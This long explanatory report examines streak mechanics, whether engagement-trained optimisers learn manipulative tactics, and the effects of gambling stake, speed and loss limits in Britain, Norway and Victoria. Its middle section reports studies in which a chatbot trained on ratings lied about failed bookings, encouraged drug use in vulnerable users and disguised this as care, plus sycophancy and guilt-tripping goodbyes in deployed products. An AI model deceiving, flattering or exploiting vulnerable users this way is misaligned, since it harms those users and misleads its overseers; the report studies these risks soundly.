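Rising rewards seem to keep people going. In *The motivating power of streaks*, Mehr, Silverman and colleagues (2025) offered some people payments that increased as they completed consecutive work tasks. These people persisted longer than others who received larger, fixed payments. The researchers think the rising payments committed people to earning as much as possible. If players respond the same way, a company can get more logins by offering smaller daily rewards that rise over time. But the participants were earning money for work, and players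 might care much less about virtual coins.

Many games have streaks as well as prizes. Silverman and Barasch found 101 apps and other products that use streaks, including Wordle and Candy Crush Saga, according to Discover Magazine. In one of their experiments, people played games inside an online survey, and more of them kept playing after their streak was broken if they could restore it. This is direct evidence of how players behave, but only over a few minutes.

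### Help with a goal, or a habit without one

A commitment device makes it harder for people to abandon their own plans. Examples include binding limits that gamblers set to gamble less and streaks, which learners can use to study more. In an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Barasch calls streaks a "win-win" because users get help with something they want to do and companies get more engagement.

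One of Duolingo's results supports this view. According to Lenny's Newsletter, retention rose significantly when learners could choose their own streak goal, and when the button said "commit to my goal" instead of "continue." People seem to respond more strongly to commitments they make themselves. But Duolingo judged the wording by whether people came back, and retention would also rise if the wording made them feel unable to stop.

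Alison Nicholson, a Duolingo user interviewed on the Charles Schwab podcast, began learning Spanish after moving to Spain. She finished the course but kept practising, partly to protect a streak of more than 1,000 days, and sometimes rushed through a lesson just before midnight. She was thinking of stopping at 1,500 days because she was no longer learning anything new and would learn more by talking to people in her village. One of the runners similarly said he had ended up doing the minimum to keep his streak going.

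Both had started with a purpose they endorsed, but continued their streaks after that purpose was gone. This is especially likely when a streak has no end date, because people have more to lose by stopping as the streak grows, whether or not the activity is still useful. The 100-day coding challenge avoided this problem by giving people a point where they could stop without failing.

Retention figures don't show whether a learner is still benefiting or only protecting a streak. Learning per session would be more informative if researchers measured it for the extra sessions that the streak prompts. Suppose a company randomly hides the streak counter from half its new users and tests everyone after a year. Users with the counter complete an average of 300 lessons and gain 30 points on the test, while those without it complete 200 and gain 28. Users with the counter gain 0.1 points per lesson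 overall, but the counter added 100 lessons and only 2 points, or 0.02 points per extra lesson.

Researchers could also ask people how much they would pay to remove the streak counter, and make some of the offers real. The answers would need careful interpretation, because someone with a 1,000-day streak might refuse to give it up for the same reason they feel trapped by it. A better offer would keep the 1,000 days permanently on the user's profile and end the daily requirement. People who would pay for that value their achievement but would rather be free of the pressure to continue.

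## Whether systems trained on engagement find these tactics by themselves

Slot machine designers said openly that they wanted people to keep playing, and Duolingo's managers said much the same about daily lessons. But companies also leave many decisions to an optimiser, a process that tries alternatives and keeps whatever scores best on a chosen measure. If that measure is engagement, the optimiser could find a way to encourage compulsive use that nobody had thought of. Simulations show that this can happen, and a laboratory experiment shows that a trained program can steer real people's choices. There is much less evidence from products on the market.

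### Three kinds of optimiser

Product teams optimise features with A/B tests. They give a new version to a random sample of users, keep the old one for the rest, and adopt whichever does better. Designers supply the variations, but as in selective breeding, nobody has to know why one does better than another. Twenty successive changes that each raise use by 1% raise it by 22% altogether, even if no single change looks objectionable.

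A recommender is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Some companies train theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) describe the usual setup, in which the program records how the user responded to recent recommendations, chooses one or more items to show, and receives a reward for clicks or likes. Engineers also set a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count.

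The language models behind chatbots can learn from their users too, for example from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply.

| Optimiser | What it can change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Product team running A/B tests | Anything a designer proposes | The measure the team chose, such as minutes or return visits, while the test lasts |
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Which items each user sees, and in what order | Clicks, likes or viewing time, either now or added up over later visits |
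| Chatbot trained on user feedback | Every word of its replies | Good ratings, or longer conversations |

An optimiser can only find tactics that use the things it can change. A recommender that only chooses videos cannot add a streak counter, while a chatbot can plead with someone not to leave, since that takes only words. A product team could introduce either tactic, but somebody would have to suggest it first.

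Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists several predictions that the company's software makes about a notification, including how likely the person is to want it and how likely they are to open the app after receiving it. These can differ, since someone may open the app because of an alert they didn't want. A system that gives more weight to the likelihood of opening the app will send more of these unwanted alerts.

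### How far ahead an optimiser looks

A myopic optimiser maximises immediate reward, while a long-horizon optimiser also counts the rewards from later visits. Suppose that under policy A, people spend 10 minutes on each visit and have an 80% chance of coming back for another. Under policy B, they spend 8 minutes and have a 90% chance of coming back. As with a gambling customer's lifetime value, the expected total is the amount per visit divided by the chance of not returning. That is 50 minutes for A (10 ÷ 0.2) and 80 for B (8 ÷ 0.1), so a myopic optimiser picks A and a long-horizon optimiser picks B.

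With the return rates swapped, A brings back 90% of people and B brings back 80%. Policy A then produces 100 minutes and B only 40, so both optimisers pick A. A longer horizon therefore favours whatever brings users back. That helps them if they return for things they are glad to have seen, but not if they return out of a habit they regret.

The length of an A/B test has a similar effect. With the original return rates, A produces more minutes of use over each user's first five possible visits (33.6 against 32.8), but B is ahead once the sixth is included (37.5 against 36.9). A team that stops the test after five visits will adopt A, even though B produces more use in the long run.

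In reinforcement learning, the same role is played by the discount factor, which sets how much each visit counts relative to the one before it. If it is below about 77%, the program picks A, and above that it picks B. An engineer might choose 70% or 90% for technical reasons, such as how reliably the program learns, without considering how the choice will affect users.

### Simulated recommenders

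A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what leads a program to change its users in this way.

The researchers first tested whether myopic programs, which learn only from immediate reward, would ignore later rewards. In a simple game, cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn, so a program that considers only the current turn should not cooperate, and ordinary myopic programs did not. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had cooperated on earlier turns tended to have higher scores, so they were less likely to be replaced. Large populations often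 ended up cooperating, although each program still learned only from its immediate reward.

A/B testing could have the same effect on a recommender. If a company trains several myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the highest monthly use, it selects for any lasting influence on users, even though it didn't train any of the recommenders to have one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news service. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it. When they compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy,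 selection produced more drift among those that were right more than 60% of the time and less among those that were less accurate.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users, who gradually came to prefer the kind of content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The study scored each recommender on how well the items users chose matched their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

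| Recommender | Match with current preferences (engagement) | Match with initial preferences | Match with preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender optimized for long-term engagement got 31% more engagement than the one optimized for immediate engagement, by shifting users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items users ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by the preferences they started with. The short-term recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

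A penalty for shifting preferences largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The method also penalizes every departure from the two reference points, including changes that people welcome, such as discovering jazz through a recommender.

The recommender learned the tactic without being told to steer users. But the researchers deliberately chose conditions in which steering users would benefit a long-horizon recommender. They acknowledge that real platforms may not meet these conditions and that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

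Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that could influence political opinions. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more partisan, as some studies of social media users had found.

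The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which they now clicked on more often. It treated the centrist user differently because it could not make a centrist more partisan in this simulation.

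Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, so a myopic recommender would never do it. But with 15 recommendations still to come, the switch increases total clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 2 percentage points. With only one to come, it would have to raise the chance by more than 30 points.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder strategy, which recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then only articles from the source that had done best. It earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because the recommender learned to polarise people even though a safer strategy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up the tactic without losing much, at least under these assumptions.

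More recent studies include compulsive use in their simulations of users. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) models people whose planning conflicts with their habits, and examines how a recommender affects light and heavy users. Researchers can use such models to find possible ways to reduce harm, but not to show that recommenders cause compulsion, because they have assumed that users are prone to it.

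### Steering real people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to push this network's choices towards a target. Finally, they had the adversary interact with real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice the adversary set whether each option would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so it could not make the target option give rewards more often, but it could control their timing. Suppose each option must carry a reward on 25 turns out of 100. If the adversary can predict when someone is about to choose the target, it can place 20 of the other option's rewards on those turns, where the person never collects them. The target then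 seems much better, although both options were assigned the same number of rewards.

The adversary also succeeded in a task that tested whether people could hold back a response, and in one that involved dealing with another player. This is good evidence that a program can learn to exploit patterns in how people make decisions, and that it can prepare by practising on a model of people. However, the researchers gave the adversary the goal of steering people, so it learned only the tactic. They also measured people's choices in a short experiment and did not test whether people struggled to stop.

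Researchers are now building models of users that could serve a similar purpose for recommenders. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that uses a person's history to predict how they will react to a recommended item, including likes and comments. It infers each user's interests, aversions and tendency to respond, and its predictions help train a recommender. The same information could improve recommendations or reveal users' weaknesses. If the model inferred that someone cannot resist videos about a former partner's new life, a recommender could learn to show that person such videos before they had used the recommender.

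### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot to produce more of the replies these users liked and fewer of those they disliked.

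In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, and the chatbot learned to write such replies. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

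The chatbot also learned to single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it encouraged those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified those 2% from details in their background, such as signs that they depended heavily on the therapist.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones. Harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

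| Strategy | Thumbs-up from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 886 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 116 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users, honest advice for the rest | 900 |

A chatbot would give honest advice if it had to treat all users alike, but if it can tell them apart, it gains another 14 ratings by harming 20 people. A company looking at the average would see satisfaction rise by 1.6% and could easily mistake this for an improvement. Gambling operators face a similar problem when they train a model to predict who will respond to bonuses.

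Safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when that data made up three quarters of the total. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any problem with the manipulative models.

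When the researchers let a chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified encouraging a vulnerable user on the grounds that it was for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But a company could read the reasoning and find only apparent concern for the user.

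All of this happened in conversations of one or two exchanges, which shows that immediate ratings are enough to teach manipulation. Training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase the harm, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training, so it is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

The main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues respond that their results need only a small minority of people to reward harmful replies, which is plausible. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on people's judgments can teach models to mislead human evaluators about whether an answer is correct.

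A real example came in April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In A/B tests, users had tended to like the new version, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

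The flattery was probably learned, and user ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of each. The episode also does not show that flattery made people use ChatGPT more than they wanted to. Many users suspect that chatbots flatter them by design. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some who call it a deliberate decision to keep them engaged and others who blame training in which human evaluators reward agreement. These users were giving opinions and could not see how the companies trained their models.

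*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, examined how popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, respond when a user says goodbye. Many replies were attempts to delay the user, either by making them feel guilty about leaving or by hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, which the researchers attributed to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

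This is some of the clearest evidence from any of these products that people continue without enjoying it more. But the origin of the tactic is unknown. A company might have written instructions for it, or the model might have learned it from user behaviour or copied the clingy goodbyes in the fiction and conversations it was trained on. The replies also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, so a company that measured only conversation length could adopt a tactic that eventually drove users away.

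To test whether training on engagement causes manipulation, a developer could measure manipulation in the same model before and after that training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a suitable measure, the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. If that share rose after engagement training but not after similar training on another metric, engagement training would be the likely cause.

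### When restraint increases use

An optimiser trained on longer-term results can also learn to annoy people less, because annoyance can reduce use over time. Facebook's data scientists ran an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that they suspected a short-term loss of use might not last, so they continued the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end the users who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more. They also reported greater satisfaction.

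This is policy B from the earlier example. A test that ended after a few weeks would have favoured sending more notifications, and every team that relied on such tests would have kept adding them. But the company reported this result itself, and companies have more reason to publish a test when it shows that treating users well helped the business. More use also doesn't prove that users benefit, because people who open an app without a prompt may be doing so out of habit.

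Instagram cut its notifications by a different method. It had been sending them to people whom a model predicted were likely to click, but switched to a model that predicted whose use of the app they would increase most. A gambling operator can target bonuses in much the same way, at the customers whose betting they increase most. According to Meta (2022), the change substantially reduced the number of notifications sent without any decline in engagement. However, some of the people who still got them may have been trying to use Instagram less.

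Both results show that engagement and users' interests can coincide. To find out when they don't, a company has to infer what users endorse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive part, which can keep watching whatever comes next, and a reflective part, which decides whether using the platform is worthwhile at all. Long sessions can therefore mean either that the content is valuable or that it is hard to stop watching.

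For example, one user might watch documentaries for 10 minutes on six days a week, and another might watch short clips for 30 minutes on two days. Both spend an hour a week on the app, so a company that counts only minutes can't tell them apart. But the first user chooses to open the app on three times as many days. If people reflect more when they decide to open an app than when they decide to keep watching, the documentaries are probably worth more to the first user than the clips are to the second.

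That inference fails if opening the app is itself impulsive. A notification can prompt an unplanned visit, and many people open Instagram out of habit. The second user might also just have more free time at weekends. A company could check by asking people which sessions they were glad of, or by looking at what they do after a week without notifications. Even a company that could tell the two users apart would have little reason to act on the difference if regretted viewing is profitable.

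### Whether a system has learned an intermittent schedule

No recommender, notification system or chatbot is publicly known to have learned to use an intermittent reward schedule to keep people engaged. Researchers have seen other tactics emerge from training. In simulations, recommenders shifted preferences and polarised users, and chatbots lied, encouraged harmful behaviour and picked out vulnerable people. Flattery probably emerged in a chatbot that the public used.

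Dezfouli and colleagues came closest, because their adversary learned when to give people rewards. But it used the rewards to influence which option people chose, and the researchers had already set the number of rewards. Nobody tested whether the same method could learn a schedule that makes people play for longer.

The recommender simulations could not have produced the tactic, because the simulated users had no particular response to unpredictable rewards for an optimiser to exploit. If they had such a response, a recommender would probably learn to exploit it, but this would reveal little about real feeds unless the response was based on human data.

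A feed can also reward users intermittently when no system has learned to do so. If a recommender's predictions are right about three times in ten, the user finds a good video at irregular intervals because the other predictions were wrong. Training a recommender to maximise immediate clicks would aim to reduce those errors. A recommender that had learned an intermittent schedule would instead hold back videos it predicted the person would like, because the wait kept them scrolling.

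A company's records could show whether this happens. An investigator would look for cases in which the recommender passed over the items it had rated most appealing, then test whether people scrolled longer than when it showed them those items. The investigator would also have to check for innocent explanations, since recommenders often mix in less promising items to add variety or learn about a user's tastes. Outsiders rarely see such records, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

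## Limits on stakes, speed and losses

A government can limit gamblers' losses without knowing whether a designer or an algorithm came up with the features that keep people playing. Some governments have capped the size of a bet, the speed of play or the total a person can lose in a month. Changing only one of these can show how much that part of the product mattered. But governments have usually changed several things at once, and the best evidence comes from the bluntest measure, Norway's removal of its slot machines in 2007.

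Most of these limits don't change the odds or the pattern of wins. So if players lose less after a cut in stakes, this shows that smaller bets made gambling cheaper, but not that unpredictable rewards became less compelling.

### A ceiling on hourly losses

A law that sets a maximum stake and a minimum spin time also sets a ceiling on the average hourly loss for any given house edge. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. With a 5% edge and a £5 stake, the ceiling is:

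1,440 × £5 × 0.05 = £360

| Product in Britain | Maximum stake | Minimum time per spin | Ceiling on average hourly loss at a 5% edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop terminals before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £900 |
| Betting-shop terminals since April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | £18 |
| Online slots since 2025, ages 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 seconds | £360 |
| Online slots since 2025, ages 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £144 |

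The betting-shop terminals were best known for roulette. Single-zero roulette has an edge of about 2.7%, so the terminals' real loss ceilings were roughly half those in the table. With the same edge and a £2 stake limit, hourly losses can be eight times as high online as on a terminal, because online spins can be eight times as fast.

The ceiling of £360 an hour applies to average losses, so an unlucky player can still lose much more. An operator could raise the ceiling by increasing the house edge, and a player with two accounts can play two games at once.

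How much money a stake limit saves depends on why the player stops. Someone who has an hour to spare will lose less at lower stakes. Someone who plays until £200 is gone will lose £200 whatever the stake, but a lower stake makes the money last longer. With a spin every 2.5 seconds and a 5% house edge, it lasts 83 minutes on average at £2 a spin, compared with 33 minutes at £5. The extra time gives the player more chances to leave. But many of the gamblers Schüll interviewed wanted to stay at the machine as long as possible, and a lower stake would help them do that.

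### The 2019 cut on betting-shop machines

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines in British betting shops that offer roulette and similar games. Customers could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds on them, while the next most popular machines had a £2 maximum, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018). The government lowered the terminals' maximum to £2 as well, with effect from 1 April 2019, as Barber reported in *Six months on* (Racing Post, 2019). CARE's *Money lost to toxic betting machines falls by nearly half* (2020) mistakenly dates the change to May 2019.

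The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* gives the Gambling Commission's figures. Players lost over £1.1 billion on the terminals in the year before the cut, and £624 million between October 2018 and September 2019. The second total is a little over 40% lower, even though half of that period came before the cut. If players lost about £550 million in the six months before the cut, they lost only about £74 million in the six months after it, a fall of more than 85%.

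Such a sudden fall is strong evidence that the limit reduced losses on these games, but it is less clear where the money went. The terminals also offered slot games that already had a £2 maximum, so players could switch to those, and these figures would not include their losses on them. Zarb-Cousin (2020), who campaigned for the cut, wrote that bookmakers were moving shop customers to more profitable online gambling. The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* credits the cut with a "consequential reduction" in harm, but lower losses on one product are weak evidence of less harm unless people's total losses also fell.

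The industry's main objection was that the cut put 4,500 betting shops and 20,000 jobs at risk, according to Zarb-Cousin, in *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false*. By March 2020 the number of shops had fallen by 639, from 8,320 to 7,681. Zarb-Cousin gives this as 6%, though it is nearly 8%, and says it was in line with the existing trend. Some closures may have come later, when the pandemic would have made it hard to tell whether the cut had caused them.

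The cut also affected people who were not losing much. A report for the charity GambleAware cites an earlier estimate that about 6% of sessions ended in a loss of more than £100. *A safer bet* (2021), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, says the £2 limit made the terminals "unplayable for many gamblers." The size of the fall in spending supports this, because spending would probably have fallen less if only the heaviest gamblers had cut back. A limit of £5 or £10 might have prevented the fastest losses while leaving more people a game they wanted to play.

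### The 2.5-second spin

On 31 October 2021, Britain began requiring online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin. It also banned automatic play, features that let players stop the reels early, and the celebration of losses as wins. Games had to display the time and money spent. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compares the six months before and after the changes, using data from a sample of operators.

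| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins at more than £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

If the figures for spins and sessions cover the same operators, the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. The Commission concluded that play had become less intense. But there were 20% more sessions, so the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%, and revenue from slots kept growing. Regular players may have split their play into more visits, or new customers who played briefly may have lowered the average. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts before and after the change.

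The effects may have been small partly because 2.5 seconds is still very fast. The experienced players Schüll described played 900 hands an hour, or one every four seconds, so this limit would not have slowed them. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many online players were already slower than the limit. Some operators had already made similar changes voluntarily, and some had introduced maximum stakes, which could explain part of the fall in large bets.

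The Commission had worried that people would bet more per spin to make up for the slower pace. The fall in large bets is evidence against this.

Players did not seem to mind the new rules, despite the objection that slower games are less fun. In September 2021, 66% of the slots players surveyed said they enjoyed the games, compared with 73% in March 2022. The share who said they spent more than they could afford fell from 33% to 25%, but the share reporting a recent binge stayed at 33%. Each survey included only about 330 players. It was open to anyone who had played in the past year, so the later answers could refer to play before the rules changed.

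Britain later required other online casino games to last at least five seconds each, according to the law firm Wiggin. This allows at most 720 games an hour.

### The online stake limits of 2025

After 2019, gamblers could bet no more than £2 a spin on betting-shop terminals, but some online slots still accepted £100. The government limited online stakes partly to treat the two sectors more equally, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024). A £5 limit for online slots took effect on 9 April 2025, followed by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May (Gambling Commission, *Online slots stake limit guidance*).

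In the Commission's earlier data, more than 96% of online spins were already at £2 or less, which casts doubt on the Institute of Economic Affairs' prediction that a £2 limit online would make games unplayable for many people, as on the terminals. Operators also offered stakes from a penny, according to the *Government response to consultation on proposals* by DCMS, the department responsible for gambling. People who preferred larger bets had a stronger complaint, particularly if they could afford them.

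Operators' revenue from online slots kept rising after the limits took effect, although the government had expected the limits to reduce it. In January to March 2025, the last quarter before the limits, online slots brought in £689 million from 23.4 billion spins (Gambling Commission, 2025). In the same quarter of 2026, they brought in £773 million from 25.1 billion spins, according to AlienWP's *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026* (2026), a secondary report of the Commission's data.

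Players therefore lost an average of 2.9 pence per spin before the limits and 3.1 pence after them, an increase of about 5%. The increase in the previous year was about the same, so the limits had no obvious effect on the total. They could still have helped some of the heaviest losers, because growth elsewhere could hide a fall in those customers' losses. Revenue might also have risen faster without the limits.

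The age rule allows a better test. Players can bet up to £2 a spin until they turn 25, and up to £5 from then on. Operators know their customers' dates of birth, so researchers could compare people just below and just above that age, who should otherwise be very similar. A jump in monthly losses at 25 would be good evidence that the stricter limit reduces them.

### Norway removes its slot machines

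In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, run by more than 100 private operators in places such as grocery stores and bus stations. Over the next four years, the amount people staked on them more than tripled, from 8.6 to 27.8 billion kroner, according to *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines, and the private operators challenged the decision in court.

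On 1 July 2006, while the case was going on, Norway banned the machines from accepting banknotes and banned change machines from the same room. Stakes fell to 23.2 billion kroner that year. If people staked at the 2005 rate in the first half of 2006, they staked about a third less in the second half. The games and the odds had not changed, which suggests that the convenience of paying mattered a good deal, as Schüll's account of bill acceptors would predict. School surveys also found less gambling and fewer signs of gambling problems among teenagers after the ban.

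The government won the case, and the machines disappeared at the end of June 2007. Few replacements arrived before 2009. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, analysed telephone surveys of about 28,000 people from 2005 to 2018. The first four rows below are their estimates of how many people had gambled in each way during the past year.

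| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% (2005–07) | 1.5% (2008–13) |
| Any gambling | 82.1% (2005–07) | 76.3% (2008–13) |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% (2005–07) | 4.2% (2008–13) |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% (2005–07) | 2.3% (2008–13) |
| Calls to the national gambling helpline | 2,100 (2005) | 657 (2008) |
| Gambling revenue, all games | 11.7 billion kroner (2005) | 7.9 billion kroner (2008) |

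Some people switched to other gambling. More women went to bingo halls, for example, where machines similar to the old ones remained. But slot machines had provided 45% of revenue in 2005, or about 5.3 billion kroner, and total revenue fell by 3.8 billion, so other gambling grew by about 1.5 billion. Even if all that growth came from former slot players, it replaced only about 28% of what people had been losing on the machines. The revenue figures may exclude some gambling on foreign websites, though the share of people using those sites rose only slightly.

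The evidence on gambling problems is mixed. Engebø and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people with at least a moderate risk of problems fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2008, then rose to 4.4% in 2010. The surveys did not all use the same methods. SINTEF used a different questionnaire and found no significant change in problem gambling. The rate was 0.7% in 2007 and 0.8% in 2008. SINTEF's surveys could have detected a change only if the rate had roughly halved or doubled, so they could have missed a smaller but useful reduction.

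*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) gives stronger evidence because it surveyed the same 1,293 machine players before and after the ban. They gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards, and even the most active players cut back. There was no sign that they had moved to other games or that an illegal market had developed. However, people who are gambling unusually heavily when a study begins often gamble less later anyway, and the study had no comparison group in a country that kept its machines.

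SINTEF also interviewed people who answered newspaper advertisements and said they had a current or past gambling problem. Seventeen of them were still playing slot machines when the ban began. Nine stopped or cut down considerably because of the ban, while the other eight gambled as much as before or more, often on bingo machines or online.

Some people who cut down said they could now go out in public without feeling drawn to the machines. In a separate SINTEF questionnaire, more than half of the 35 people who had played at least weekly were pleased that the machines had gone. The group is small, but the result suggests that some regular players had wanted to play but, on reflection, preferred not to have the opportunity.

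### Norway's compulsory loss limits

The replacement machines, called Multix, required a personal card and enforced a maximum loss. Norsk Tipping installed only about one for every five of the old slot machines. Few people played them, but it is unclear how much the loss limit contributed, because the card requirement and the smaller number of machines also made gambling harder.

In 2016 Norsk Tipping introduced a compulsory loss limit across all its games. Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers* explains that players choose their own monthly limit, up to 20,000 kroner. By 2023 the riskiest games also had lower maximums, such as 5,000 kroner for online casino games and 2,700 for Multix.

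The 5,000-kroner limit is about 425 euros. Someone losing at Britain's maximum rate of £360 an hour would reach it in roughly an hour, and could lose that much every evening because the British stake and speed limits do not cap total losses. The Norwegian system restricts most players very little, since the average limit they set themselves is 3,600 kroner, according to Norsk Tipping, well below the overall maximum of 20,000. But that maximum is far too high to protect someone on a low income who sets a high limit.

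Norwegian players seemed to accept the system. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 of Norsk Tipping's online customers. Four-fifths viewed the overall limit positively, and very few gambled with another company after reaching their own limit. But people who had left Norsk Tipping because of the limit would have been unlikely to take part.

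An operator's revenue cannot show how many players left for other companies. When Norsk Tipping lowered its limit for online games from 10,000 to 5,000 kroner, it estimated that its customers would lose 250 to 300 million kroner less a year. The company said the reduction could be larger if players moved to companies without limits (Norsk Tipping). In that case, the larger reduction would make the policy look more successful even though it protected fewer people.

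The share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019, even though the overall limit took effect during that time. Engebø and colleagues mention riskier games and gambling by phone as possible reasons. The rate then halved, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*. The ministry credits several measures, including blocking payments to foreign gambling companies. Loss limits may work much better when it is hard to gamble elsewhere, but these figures do not separate the effects of loss limits and payment blocking.

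Compulsory limits are also simpler to run under a monopoly. *Limit-setting in online gambling* found that only Finland, Norway and Germany had limits that covered a whole gambling system, and that monopolies made this possible in Finland and Norway. In Britain, many online gamblers use more than one company, so a separate limit at each company would protect them much less than a single limit across all companies.

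### Victoria's voluntary limits

Precommitment means setting a limit on money or time before play begins. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a voluntary version, YourPlay, on every gaming machine in its hotels and clubs. Players could get a card, set a limit and receive alerts as they approached it. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that players used the cards for only 0.01% of the money staked on these machines in 2017–18.

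The venues were partly responsible. Researchers posing as customers tried to join YourPlay on 157 visits and got a working card with the limit they had asked for on only 24. On 58 visits they got no card, and on another 31 the card did not work. Staff made at least one negative comment about the scheme on 46 visits and discouraged the researcher from joining on ten. Venues earned money when customers kept playing, so they had little reason to promote a tool that might persuade people to stop.

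Better service would probably have increased use of the scheme, but perhaps not by much. Similar voluntary schemes elsewhere accounted for 0.8%, 1.2% and 13% of the money staked. Whetton and colleagues thought that 1 to 5% had been achievable in Victoria, which would still have left at least 95% of the money staked without a limit.

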